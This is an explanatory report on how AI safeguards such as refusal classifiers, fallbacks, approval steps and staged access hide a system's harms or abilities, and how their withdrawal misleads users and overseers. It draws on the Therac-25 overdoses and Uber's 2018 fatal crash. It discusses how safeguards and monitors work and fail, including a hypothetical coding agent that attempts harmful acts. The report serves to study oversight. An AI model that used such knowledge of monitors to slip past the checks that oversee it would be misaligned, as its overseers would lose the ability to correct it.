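# How Withdrawn AI Safeguards Affect What Users and Overseers Believe

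## How a safeguard shapes what people believe about a system

An AI safeguard is any addition to an AI system that blocks, checks or limits what the system does or who may use it. Developers often release a system under strict safeguards and relax them later, as they learn more about the risks or build more precise controls. Many people form their view of the system while the safeguard is still running. A programmer may decide then how closely to check a coding tool, and a regulator may read a short list of incidents and judge the product safe. It is unclear whether such judgments still hold once the safeguard is gone. Few researchers have measured the same people's beliefs before and after a developer removed an AI safeguard, so much of the evidence comes from older research on automation and from fields such as driving and medicine.

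### Safeguards, withdrawal and calibration

Most people have seen a chatbot refuse a request, such as one for an email that will trick a colleague out of a password. Developers produce these refusals partly by training the model to decline such requests and partly by running a classifier, a smaller model that checks whether a request or an action should be blocked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both methods and treats the reliability of the training as an open question. A product can continue the conversation after a block by using a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model, or to a person for approval.

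A human-in-the-loop step requires a person to approve or carry out an action before the system continues. For example, a coding assistant might wait for the user to click before it deletes a folder. OpenAI advises companies that build security tools on its models to check each proposed action against the agreed scope, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and block the action when no review is available.

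Under staged access, a developer releases a system to a few approved users first and to more people later. For example, a security tester might get a model's full hacking ability after an identity check while everyone else waits. OpenAI started such a pilot in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). One product can combine several safeguards. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, rerouted suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2, and let verified users keep the stronger model.

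*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical measures against misuse by users. It separates system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of a model, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from reaching the model. Approval steps mostly guard against the system's own mistakes, so a study of how safeguards affect beliefs needs the broader definition.

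Withdrawal means removing, narrowing or switching off a safeguard, whether or not anyone meant it to be temporary. Narrowing is common. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that at first blocked almost all biology questions to the company's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, and biology questions then triggered about 85% fewer fallbacks in the company's tests.

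Calibration is the match between what a person believes a system can or will do and what it actually can or will do. The term comes from research on trust in machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* used it for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) applies the same scheme to current AI. In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude that rests on beliefs and guides behaviour, but other factors also affect both trust and behaviour. A person with accurate beliefs may still rely too heavily on a machine for lack of time.

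Lee and See also distinguish between trust with high functional specificity, where a person judges the parts of a machine separately, and trust with low specificity, where the person judges only the whole. A user who cannot tell a model from the filter around it can trust only the combination, which changes when the filter is withdrawn.

### The arithmetic of masking

People who watch a system under a safeguard see the output of both together. If the underlying rate is how often the system would do something harmful with nothing to stop it, and the catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the safeguard stops, then:

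visible harm rate = underlying rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a coding agent attempts a harmful act in 1% of sessions, and a safeguard stops 90% of those attempts. In 1,000 sessions, the agent makes 10 attempts, the safeguard stops 9, and observers see 1. After the safeguard is withdrawn, they see 10 in every 1,000 sessions, although the agent has not changed. Masking occurs when a safeguard keeps a system's faults or abilities out of the record people learn from.

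When a safeguard is withdrawn, visible harm rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate), so the most effective safeguards leave the most misleading records.

| Catch rate | Harmful acts seen per 1,000 sessions, safeguard on | Harmful acts seen per 1,000 sessions, safeguard off | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10 | 100 times |

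The problem is worse because few people see 1,000 sessions. With the 90% safeguard on, a person who has used the agent 100 times has about a 90% chance of never having seen it do harm. Experience after the safeguard is withdrawn corrects this impression slowly, because about half of users would get through their first 69 unprotected sessions without an incident.

Chemical engineers have used the same multiplication since the 1990s, in a method called layer of protection analysis. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, gives the example of a fuel depot that fills its tanks 50 times a year. Staff connect the wrong tank in about 1 fill out of 200, so without protection this mistake alone could cause an overfill every four years. Chambers assumes that a high-level alarm fails one time in ten, which extends the interval to forty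 years, longer than most careers at the depot. The engineers start with the unprotected frequency and calculate how many failures will still get through. An ordinary observer of an AI product sees only the failures that get through and must work backwards to the unprotected frequency, usually without knowing what share the safeguard catches.

The depot also shows that the catch rate can differ between faults, which the formula ignores by treating it as a single number. The alarm reads the same gauge that staff use to control the filling, so if the gauge sticks, the alarm doesn't sound and the catch rate for that fault is zero. AI safeguards may likewise stop nearly all harm of one type and little of another. Staged access needs a further correction because approved users may ask for fewer harmful things than the public will, in which case their clean record is only partly due to the system.

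A safeguard can mask a fault that is getting worse as well as one that is constant. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failing industrial process by continually compensating for it, so that operators don't notice the trend until they can no longer control the process.

### What visible blocks reveal

An observer who can see the blocks can correct for the masking. In the worked example, the log records 1 harmful act and 9 blocks, which add up to the true figure of 10 in 1,000.

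Adding blocked acts to visible ones gives the true rate only if every block was justified, and safeguards also stop harmless requests. Suppose the log showed 60 blocks, of which 9 stopped real harm. Adding all 60 to the 1 visible act would give 61 in 1,000, about six times the true rate of 10 in 1,000. The observer has to multiply the blocks by the share that were justified (here 15%) before adding them. This correction can be large, as it was for Anthropic's biology classifier. Anthropic accepted a high number of false alarms at launch so that it could release early, and found that the retrained version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Most of the fallbacks that disappeared had therefore been triggered by questions that the company was content for the model to answer. Anyone who took the launch fallbacks as a count of dangerous behaviour would have thought the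 model, or its users, far worse than they were.

A single block is also hard for a user to interpret. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users that the checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so text the user never wrote can cause a block. The product does display a notice when it switches models and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it, so a user can at least avoid blaming the stronger model for the weaker one's answer.

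Users are not told when a hidden safeguard acts. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the accompanying technical document disclosed a safeguard against using the model to develop frontier AI. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog that, according to the document, this safeguard would not be visible to users, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity. The model would still answer, but less well. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it apologized and changed the policy a day after the release. The company told Fortune (2026) that, from that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model.

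Such a small share could barely change the average user's opinion. But the affected requests came from people who build AI models, and a specialist who got several weakened answers in a row could reasonably have concluded that the model was poor at the work. This is an inference from the design, as nobody appears to have measured what those users believed, and the hidden version lasted only days. Hidden rerouting can also happen without a policy of secrecy. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it planned to add notices for users it was already rerouting to a weaker model.

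### When the safeguard is weak

A safeguard that catches 20% of harmful acts hides very little. Observers see 8 acts in 1,000 sessions instead of the 10 they would see without it, so its withdrawal should hardly surprise them. The danger is that they will credit the safeguard when they see no incidents. If the safeguard is an approval step, for example, 50 sessions without an incident are almost no evidence that it works, because the chance of such a run is about 67% with the step and 61% without it.

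Weak human checks may be especially easy to overrate, because people can see that somebody is checking. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of AI systems that attach explanations to their answers, cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content, and relied on the AI more. People may plausibly treat an approval button the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

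Overrating a safeguard can also make people fear the system behind it too much. A careful observer who sees 8 harmful acts in 1,000 sessions, and wrongly believes the safeguard catches 90%, will calculate that the system would commit 80 without it. After the safeguard is withdrawn, the system commits 10 in the same number of sessions. The direction of the error depends on what people think the safeguard was doing, so it can't be predicted from the formula alone.

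### Other routes to error

Masking distorts the evidence that reaches people, and automation complacency reduces how much of that evidence they take in. Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less because they have come to expect it to work. Lee and See observe that people may monitor a trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. After a withdrawal, the two effects would compound. If users of the example agent notice only half of its 10 harmful acts, they will count 5 and think the system is twice as safe as it is. Most research on complacency concerns pilots and doctors.

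Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk when they feel better protected and less when they feel less protected. They may hand an agent riskier jobs because it has an approval step, and take those jobs back when the step is removed. If they do, the underlying rate falls after withdrawal, and the formula overstates the jump. This would protect only users who notice the change. How much people compensate, if at all, is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns motorcycle helmet laws.

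People may also read a missing warning as a sign of safety. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no warnings; for the rest, half the false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but slightly raised belief in the untagged false headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought that an untagged headline had passed a check.

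That first effect was tiny. It was larger when the researchers used a bolder stamp and asked 1,568 further participants which headlines they would consider sharing. Participants who saw the stamps would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, against 29.8% in the control group. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, making it clear that unstamped headlines had not been checked, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

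Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model that a perfectly rational reader would make the same inference. In the case of the coding agent, suppose that 1 in 100 actions is harmful, and that warnings accompany 90% of harmful actions and no harmless ones. The chance that an action without a warning is harmful is then about 1 in 1,000. A user who relies on that figure is right while the warnings run. Once the developer switches them off, the chance rises to 1 in 100, and a user who still relies on the old figure underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. The headline experiments tested partial warnings but never withdrew any, so applying the inference to withdrawn warnings is an extrapolation.

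### Expecting too little, and staying too cautious

These routes can lead people to trust a system too much, because the safeguard hid its harms, or too little, because the safeguard hid its useful abilities. The same safeguard can cause both errors. For example, a classifier that stops a model from answering chemistry questions hides how capable the model is at chemistry, so people may underestimate both the harm it could do and the help it could give.

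The opposite error is to stay too cautious after a fault has been fixed. Lee and See report laboratory studies in which operators' trust did not fully recover when a machine became more reliable. They suggest this happened because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automation work, and so could not learn that it had improved. A doctor who gave up on Fable 5 after a week of biology fallbacks would likewise not find out about the August change unless the news came from elsewhere.

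Neither error corrects itself immediately. In the studies Lee and See review, a fault affected trust most at first and then less and less for a while afterwards. A model with this kind of inertia accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. More recent work with AI suggests that beliefs may also resist correction. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), corrective feedback often did not change the beliefs participants reported.

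### Beliefs, skill and vigilance

An accident after a safeguard is withdrawn does not by itself show that anyone held a false belief, because operators can also lose skill and attention. Bainbridge described both problems. Physical skills decay without practice, so experienced operators who have spent years monitoring a plant may handle it like beginners when they have to take over from the automation. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

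People can lose attention or skill even when their beliefs about a system are accurate. A programmer may know that a coding agent damages files in 1% of sessions and still miss the bad command, out of boredom or because they haven't written such commands by hand in years. Better information would help someone with a wrong belief, but this programmer needs practice or a better alarm instead. Accident reports seldom record what the people involved believed, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the cause was a wrong belief, inattention or lost skill.

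### A study that would test the claim

A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups that use the same AI system on the same tasks. One group would start with the safeguard and then lose it, one would never have it, and one would keep it throughout. At set points, the researchers would ask everyone to estimate in how many of the next 100 sessions the system would do something harmful if nothing stopped it. They would ask for a similar estimate of what it could do well, then compare the answers with the system's measured behaviour without the safeguard.

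If masking has a lasting effect, people who lost the safeguard should estimate less harm than people who never had it, and their estimates should fall below the measured rate. If both groups give the same wrong estimate, the safeguard did not cause the error. The group that keeps the safeguard shows how far beliefs drift over time alone. The study should also vary whether participants see the blocks and whether they learn of the withdrawal. To detect excessive caution, the researchers would also need a version in which they repair the system when they remove the safeguard.

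A general questionnaire would not measure whether people's trust is calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects that much research relies on such questionnaires, although calibration is a relation between a person's judgment and a system's actual capability. It also notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour, so the study should record how often participants check the system's work and separately test whether they can still do the work themselves. The study should ask few questions, because *The Belief Update Gate* lists fatigue from repeated questioning as one possible reason its participants' answers stopped changing.

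Rare harms are hard to study because no volunteer will sit through 1,000 sessions to see one. Researchers could raise the rate of harmful acts, before any are caught, to 20% of sessions. If the safeguard caught 90% of them, a participant would see about 1 harmful act in 50 sessions with it and 10 in 50 without it. However, the system studied would then be much worse than any a company would sell.

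## The Therac-25 radiation machine, which lost its hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors, but its hardware safety devices kept the error from hurting anyone. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that built the Therac-25, left many of those devices out of the new model and relied on software instead. Nobody removed interlocks from machines already in use. Because the same error ran in hospitals both with and without a hardware safeguard, the case is an unusually direct example of masking.

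In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government records. They had no detailed information about how AECL developed its software, so they inferred much of what happened inside the company from correspondence and testimony.

### How the interlocks worked

An interlock is a device that stops a machine from operating unless some condition holds. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens.

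The Therac machines fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the narrow beam over a wider area, which made it weak enough to be safe. For deeper tissue, the beam struck a metal target and produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. On the Therac-25, a turntable held the magnets, the X-ray parts and, in a third position, a mirror that let staff line up the patient with ordinary light. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a fatal dose.

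On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the beam's sweep and kept the beam from turning on if something was wrong. Mechanical interlocks gave further protection, and both worked independently of the computer. On the Therac-25, the computer moved the turntable and also checked its position by reading three small switches. Some hardware protection remained, but a software error could now leave the turntable in the wrong position and also keep the computer from detecting it.

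| Machine | Treatment | Role of the computer | Main protection against a wrong beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-6 | X-rays | Convenience only | Standard hardware interlocks |
| Therac-20 | X-rays and electrons | Convenience only | Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks |
| Therac-25 | X-rays and electrons | Full control | Mostly software checks |

A single programmer developed the Therac-25's software over several years from the Therac-6 program, and AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron treatment.

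### The six overdoses

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, but the overdoses hit smaller areas. The figures below are estimates that physicists and AECL staff made afterwards.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | Explanation at the time |
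|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | None; AECL ruled out the suspected fault |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Faulty switch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but less than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery | "Cause unknown" |
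| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Possible electric shock |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Brain damage; died three weeks later | Software error |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications | A different software error |

The first Tyler accident began with a typing mistake. The operator entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor back up to correct it, and started the beam. Leveson and Turner used AECL's own description of the program to trace what went wrong:

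1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete, with X-rays selected.
2. It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. The program was meant to look for edits while it waited. But it cleared the flag that controlled this check during the first of several short delays, and so missed any later edit.
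5. Another part of the program did read the correction, and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The program then went ahead with beam settings for X-rays and a turntable set for electrons. It had no check that compared the two.

The screen showed the corrected entry and the words "beam ready". Only a fast typist could trigger the error, so it became more likely as operators gained experience. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could reproduce it at will.

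The error behind the 1987 accident in Yakima depended on even finer timing. The program checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass through that part of the program. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on with the mirror in its path.

### The same error on the Therac-20

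After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, tried to find out whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. At first he could not reproduce it. But he had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then stopped for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and traced the problem to the error that had caused the overdoses in Tyler.

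The Therac-20's circuits had stopped the beam each time this error occurred, so a hospital could not have learned about the error by counting injuries, however long it used the machine.

The blocks were visible and had been occurring since the center acquired the machine. But a blown fuse looked like a minor electrical problem, and the link to the software became known only after patients had died in Texas.

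The fuses also show that how often the error occurred depended on who was typing. Beginners triggered it on the Therac-20 by making odd corrections, and an experienced operator triggered it on the Therac-25 by making a correction quickly. Even a perfect count of blown fuses in Chicago would therefore have been a poor guide to how often the error would occur in Tyler. Leveson (2017) concludes more broadly in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in the context of a particular system, so software that was safe in one machine may not be safe in another.

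### What the safety analysis left out

AECL analyzed the safety of the Therac-25 in March 1983 using a fault tree, which starts from a hazard such as an overdose and works back through the failures that could cause it. The analysts put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 1 in 100 billion and of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 1 in 250 million, but they didn't justify either number in their report.

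The analysts assumed that testing on a simulator and use "under field conditions on teletherapy units" had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining errors out of the calculation. They counted only computer faults caused by broken hardware or random disturbances. The tiny probabilities they calculated therefore did not include the chance that a working computer would carry out faulty instructions.

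After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the turntable switches and redesigned the system that read the switches. The company then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

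In a later analysis, completed in 1988, AECL did count software failures. It assigned each the same rate, one per 10,000 hours, based on the past performance of the Therac-25's software. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability.

### Why operators carried on

The Therac-25 stopped often, usually for harmless reasons. Many of its error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A serious fault required a complete reset, but if the program classed a fault as minor, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

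In Hamilton, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing "P" and getting the same result until the machine locked after its fifth pause. In Tyler, the display showed 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. The sensors gave a low reading because they could not measure such an intense beam, so the operator had reason to think the patient needed more. Neither the video monitor nor the intercom was working that day, and she pressed "P" while the patient was trying to get up from the table.

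An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. Her instructors had also told her that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Her inattention came from habit, like that of a computer user who approves prompts without reading them, and her belief about overdoses came from training, so neither depended on the Therac-20's record.

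Operators were also under pressure to treat patients quickly. According to *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools*, a teaching case from ComputingCases.org, they sometimes repeated a treatment up to twelve times on an unreliable machine. Operators and physicists had occasionally bypassed a safety mechanism with jumper cables when they thought doing so was harmless, so hardware protection could also fail because of staff habits.

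### How the maker and regulators responded

After the accident in Marietta, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. The patient sued in November 1985, but AECL did not investigate, and other hospitals heard nothing.

AECL responded more strongly to the Hamilton accident, telling users to check the turntable by eye before treatment. After modifying the machines, it told users they could return to normal procedures. AECL thus withdrew another safeguard, the temporary human check, because it believed it had fixed the fault.

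The machine in Yakima was modified in early September 1985 and burned a patient that December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had installed extra safety devices, and he cited the claimed safety improvement of five orders of magnitude. AECL also assured the hospital in writing that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Nobody established the exact cause, so we can't know whether a check by eye would have prevented the burn. But the burn's striped pattern resembled that of a burn in January 1987, when the turntable was visibly in the wrong position. After that second accident, AECL asked users to resume checking by eye.

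Canada's radiation regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic were more sceptical. The consultant recommended in September 1985 that an independent device verify the turntable's position, and the regulator asked AECL for one in November. The regulator also wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it by pressing "P". AECL reduced the number of retries from five to three but installed no independent device.

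When AECL's engineers visited Tyler in March 1986, they could not reproduce the malfunction either. According to Hager, the hospital's physicist, they told him that the company knew of no overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, and the second Tyler patient received a fatal dose four days later. Hager and the operator worked out the sequence of keystrokes that caused the malfunction only after this second overdose.

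As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter to users described neither the defect nor the danger, and declared the machine defective on May 2. The agency had learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. Hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries at the time, and according to a government study, the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

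### How far masking explains the accidents

There is good evidence that the Therac-20's hardware hid a dangerous software error, but it is less certain that the Therac-20's clean record led anyone to trust the Therac-25.

AECL's 1983 analysis offers some support, because it cited field use as a reason to ignore programming errors, though it did not specify which machines. Huff (2003), in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, goes further, stating that the analysts assumed the software was sound because the older machines had run for years without detectable errors. This is plausible, but Leveson and Turner do not document that reasoning, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20, which counts against it. The programmer never testified, and AECL employees could not tell lawyers anything about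 his training.

The FDA's procedure also carried the old record over to the new machine, whatever individual officials believed. The agency let AECL sell the Therac-25 as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. Huff calls this optimistic because most of the safety mechanisms had moved into software. The physicist J. A. Rawlinson came closest to describing masking from the user's side when he wrote that the excellent record of medical accelerators had reassured his profession and perhaps "spoiled" it, but he was referring to accelerators in general and did not mention interlocks.

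A clean record can also mislead without any masking. The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients over two years on its Therac-25 before its first accident. Even if the machine overdosed one patient in 500, a clinic would have about a 37% chance of treating 500 patients without an overdose. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, Leveson argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the company took this as proof that it was safe.

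The errors themselves came from poor engineering. AECL wrote little documentation, tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine, and let different parts of the program change shared data without proper coordination. Better knowledge of the Therac-20 might have exposed the Tyler error early, but Leveson and Turner report no sign that the older machine also had the 1987 Yakima error.

Masking explains even less about why the accidents took so long to stop. The Therac-25 began injuring patients in June 1985, and reports of those injuries reached AECL. The company kept denying that overdoses were possible because it investigated poorly and trusted its own calculations. If masking contributed, it did so earlier, when AECL chose to rely on the software.

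### Putting the hardware back

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. An FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The regulators therefore insisted on hardware that worked independently of the software.

AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an interlock that required the target and flattener to be in place for X-rays. A sensor would show operators the turntable's exact position, as the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. Any fault in the dose measurement would now end the treatment and require the operator to re-enter all the settings. AECL also agreed to replace the cryptic messages with meaningful ones. Its later safety analysis led to further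 interlocks to back up the software that controlled the beam's energy and sweep.

Some users had not waited for the company. The clinic in Vancouver had already added an interlock of its own, which AECL called redundant.

The refitted machines went back into service, and Huff reports no further accidents. As with the Therac-20, that record is evidence about the software and hardware together. Ed Miller, the FDA official who oversaw the case, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software error but was confident the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

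## Self-driving cars that lost their second operators and safety monitors

Companies developing self-driving cars usually start with a person on board who can take over when the software fails. Like the hardware interlocks on the Therac-20, this person stops some software errors from hurting anyone, which also keeps those errors out of the crash record. Unlike an interlock, a person can stop paying attention. Uber removed one of the two people in its test cars in autumn 2017, and about five months later one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Tesla began removing the monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and by the end of September the cars had driven nearly two million miles without monitors.

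### Uber's second operator and Volvo's brakes

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. This account follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video.

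Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet that was simpler to use and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. The company told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars.

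The NTSB saw the change as removing a safeguard, though Uber may not have, since the tagger's main job was to take notes. A second person could spot a hazard the first had missed and remind the first to keep watching. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber had already given up another safeguard. The XC90 came with a system that could recognize pedestrians, warn of collisions, and brake if the driver did not react. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals, and because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

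Uber's software did not fully replace the safeguards Uber had switched off. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over but got no alert. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

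The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency. Uber's rules required operators to watch both the road and the software, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over when necessary to avoid a collision.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
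| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicts a collision and holds off braking, with no alert |
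| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The one-second delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator begins to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers and the company trained them for it.

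An alert at the start of the one-second delay might not have saved the pedestrian. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. An alert before the crash would have given her 1.2 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

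Volvo's system might also have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. In 17 of them, automatic braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection could work. But when Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove the same car model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

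### The operator's phone and the company's decisions

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On her first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it.

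The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is an inference from research in other fields, which found that people notice a machine's failures less reliably when failures are rare. It fits her experience, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But the show was already streaming when the car reached public roads, so boredom on that drive can't be the whole explanation. Investigators also ruled out poor knowledge of the system as a factor, so she may have known that the car could fail and watched the show anyway.

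Uber also managed safety poorly. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video and could not document how often they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The company relied on operators as a safeguard without measuring how well that safeguard worked. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

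The operator's phone use doesn't settle whether removing the second operator mattered. A colleague in the next seat might have seen the pedestrian, and the operator might never have started the show with someone beside her. Both are plausible but can't be tested. The NTSB concluded only that the removal took away a layer of protection and made Uber's weak supervision more harmful.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between braking commands, which resolved the technical conflict that had led Uber to switch off Volvo's system and allowed the system to stay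 on.

Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at the new, lower speed. The revised software kept track of an object's earlier positions and accounted for jaywalkers. In the company's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### What 50,000 trips left out

By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all its test sites since September 2016. No test car hit a pedestrian in any of them, and in 33 another vehicle hit the Uber car.

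This record proves little, though it looks reassuring. If Uber's cars, with their operators, hit a pedestrian on average once in every 17,000 trips on that route, they would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 trips without hitting one. The record also leaves out every occasion when an operator braked for a jaywalker whom the software would have hit.

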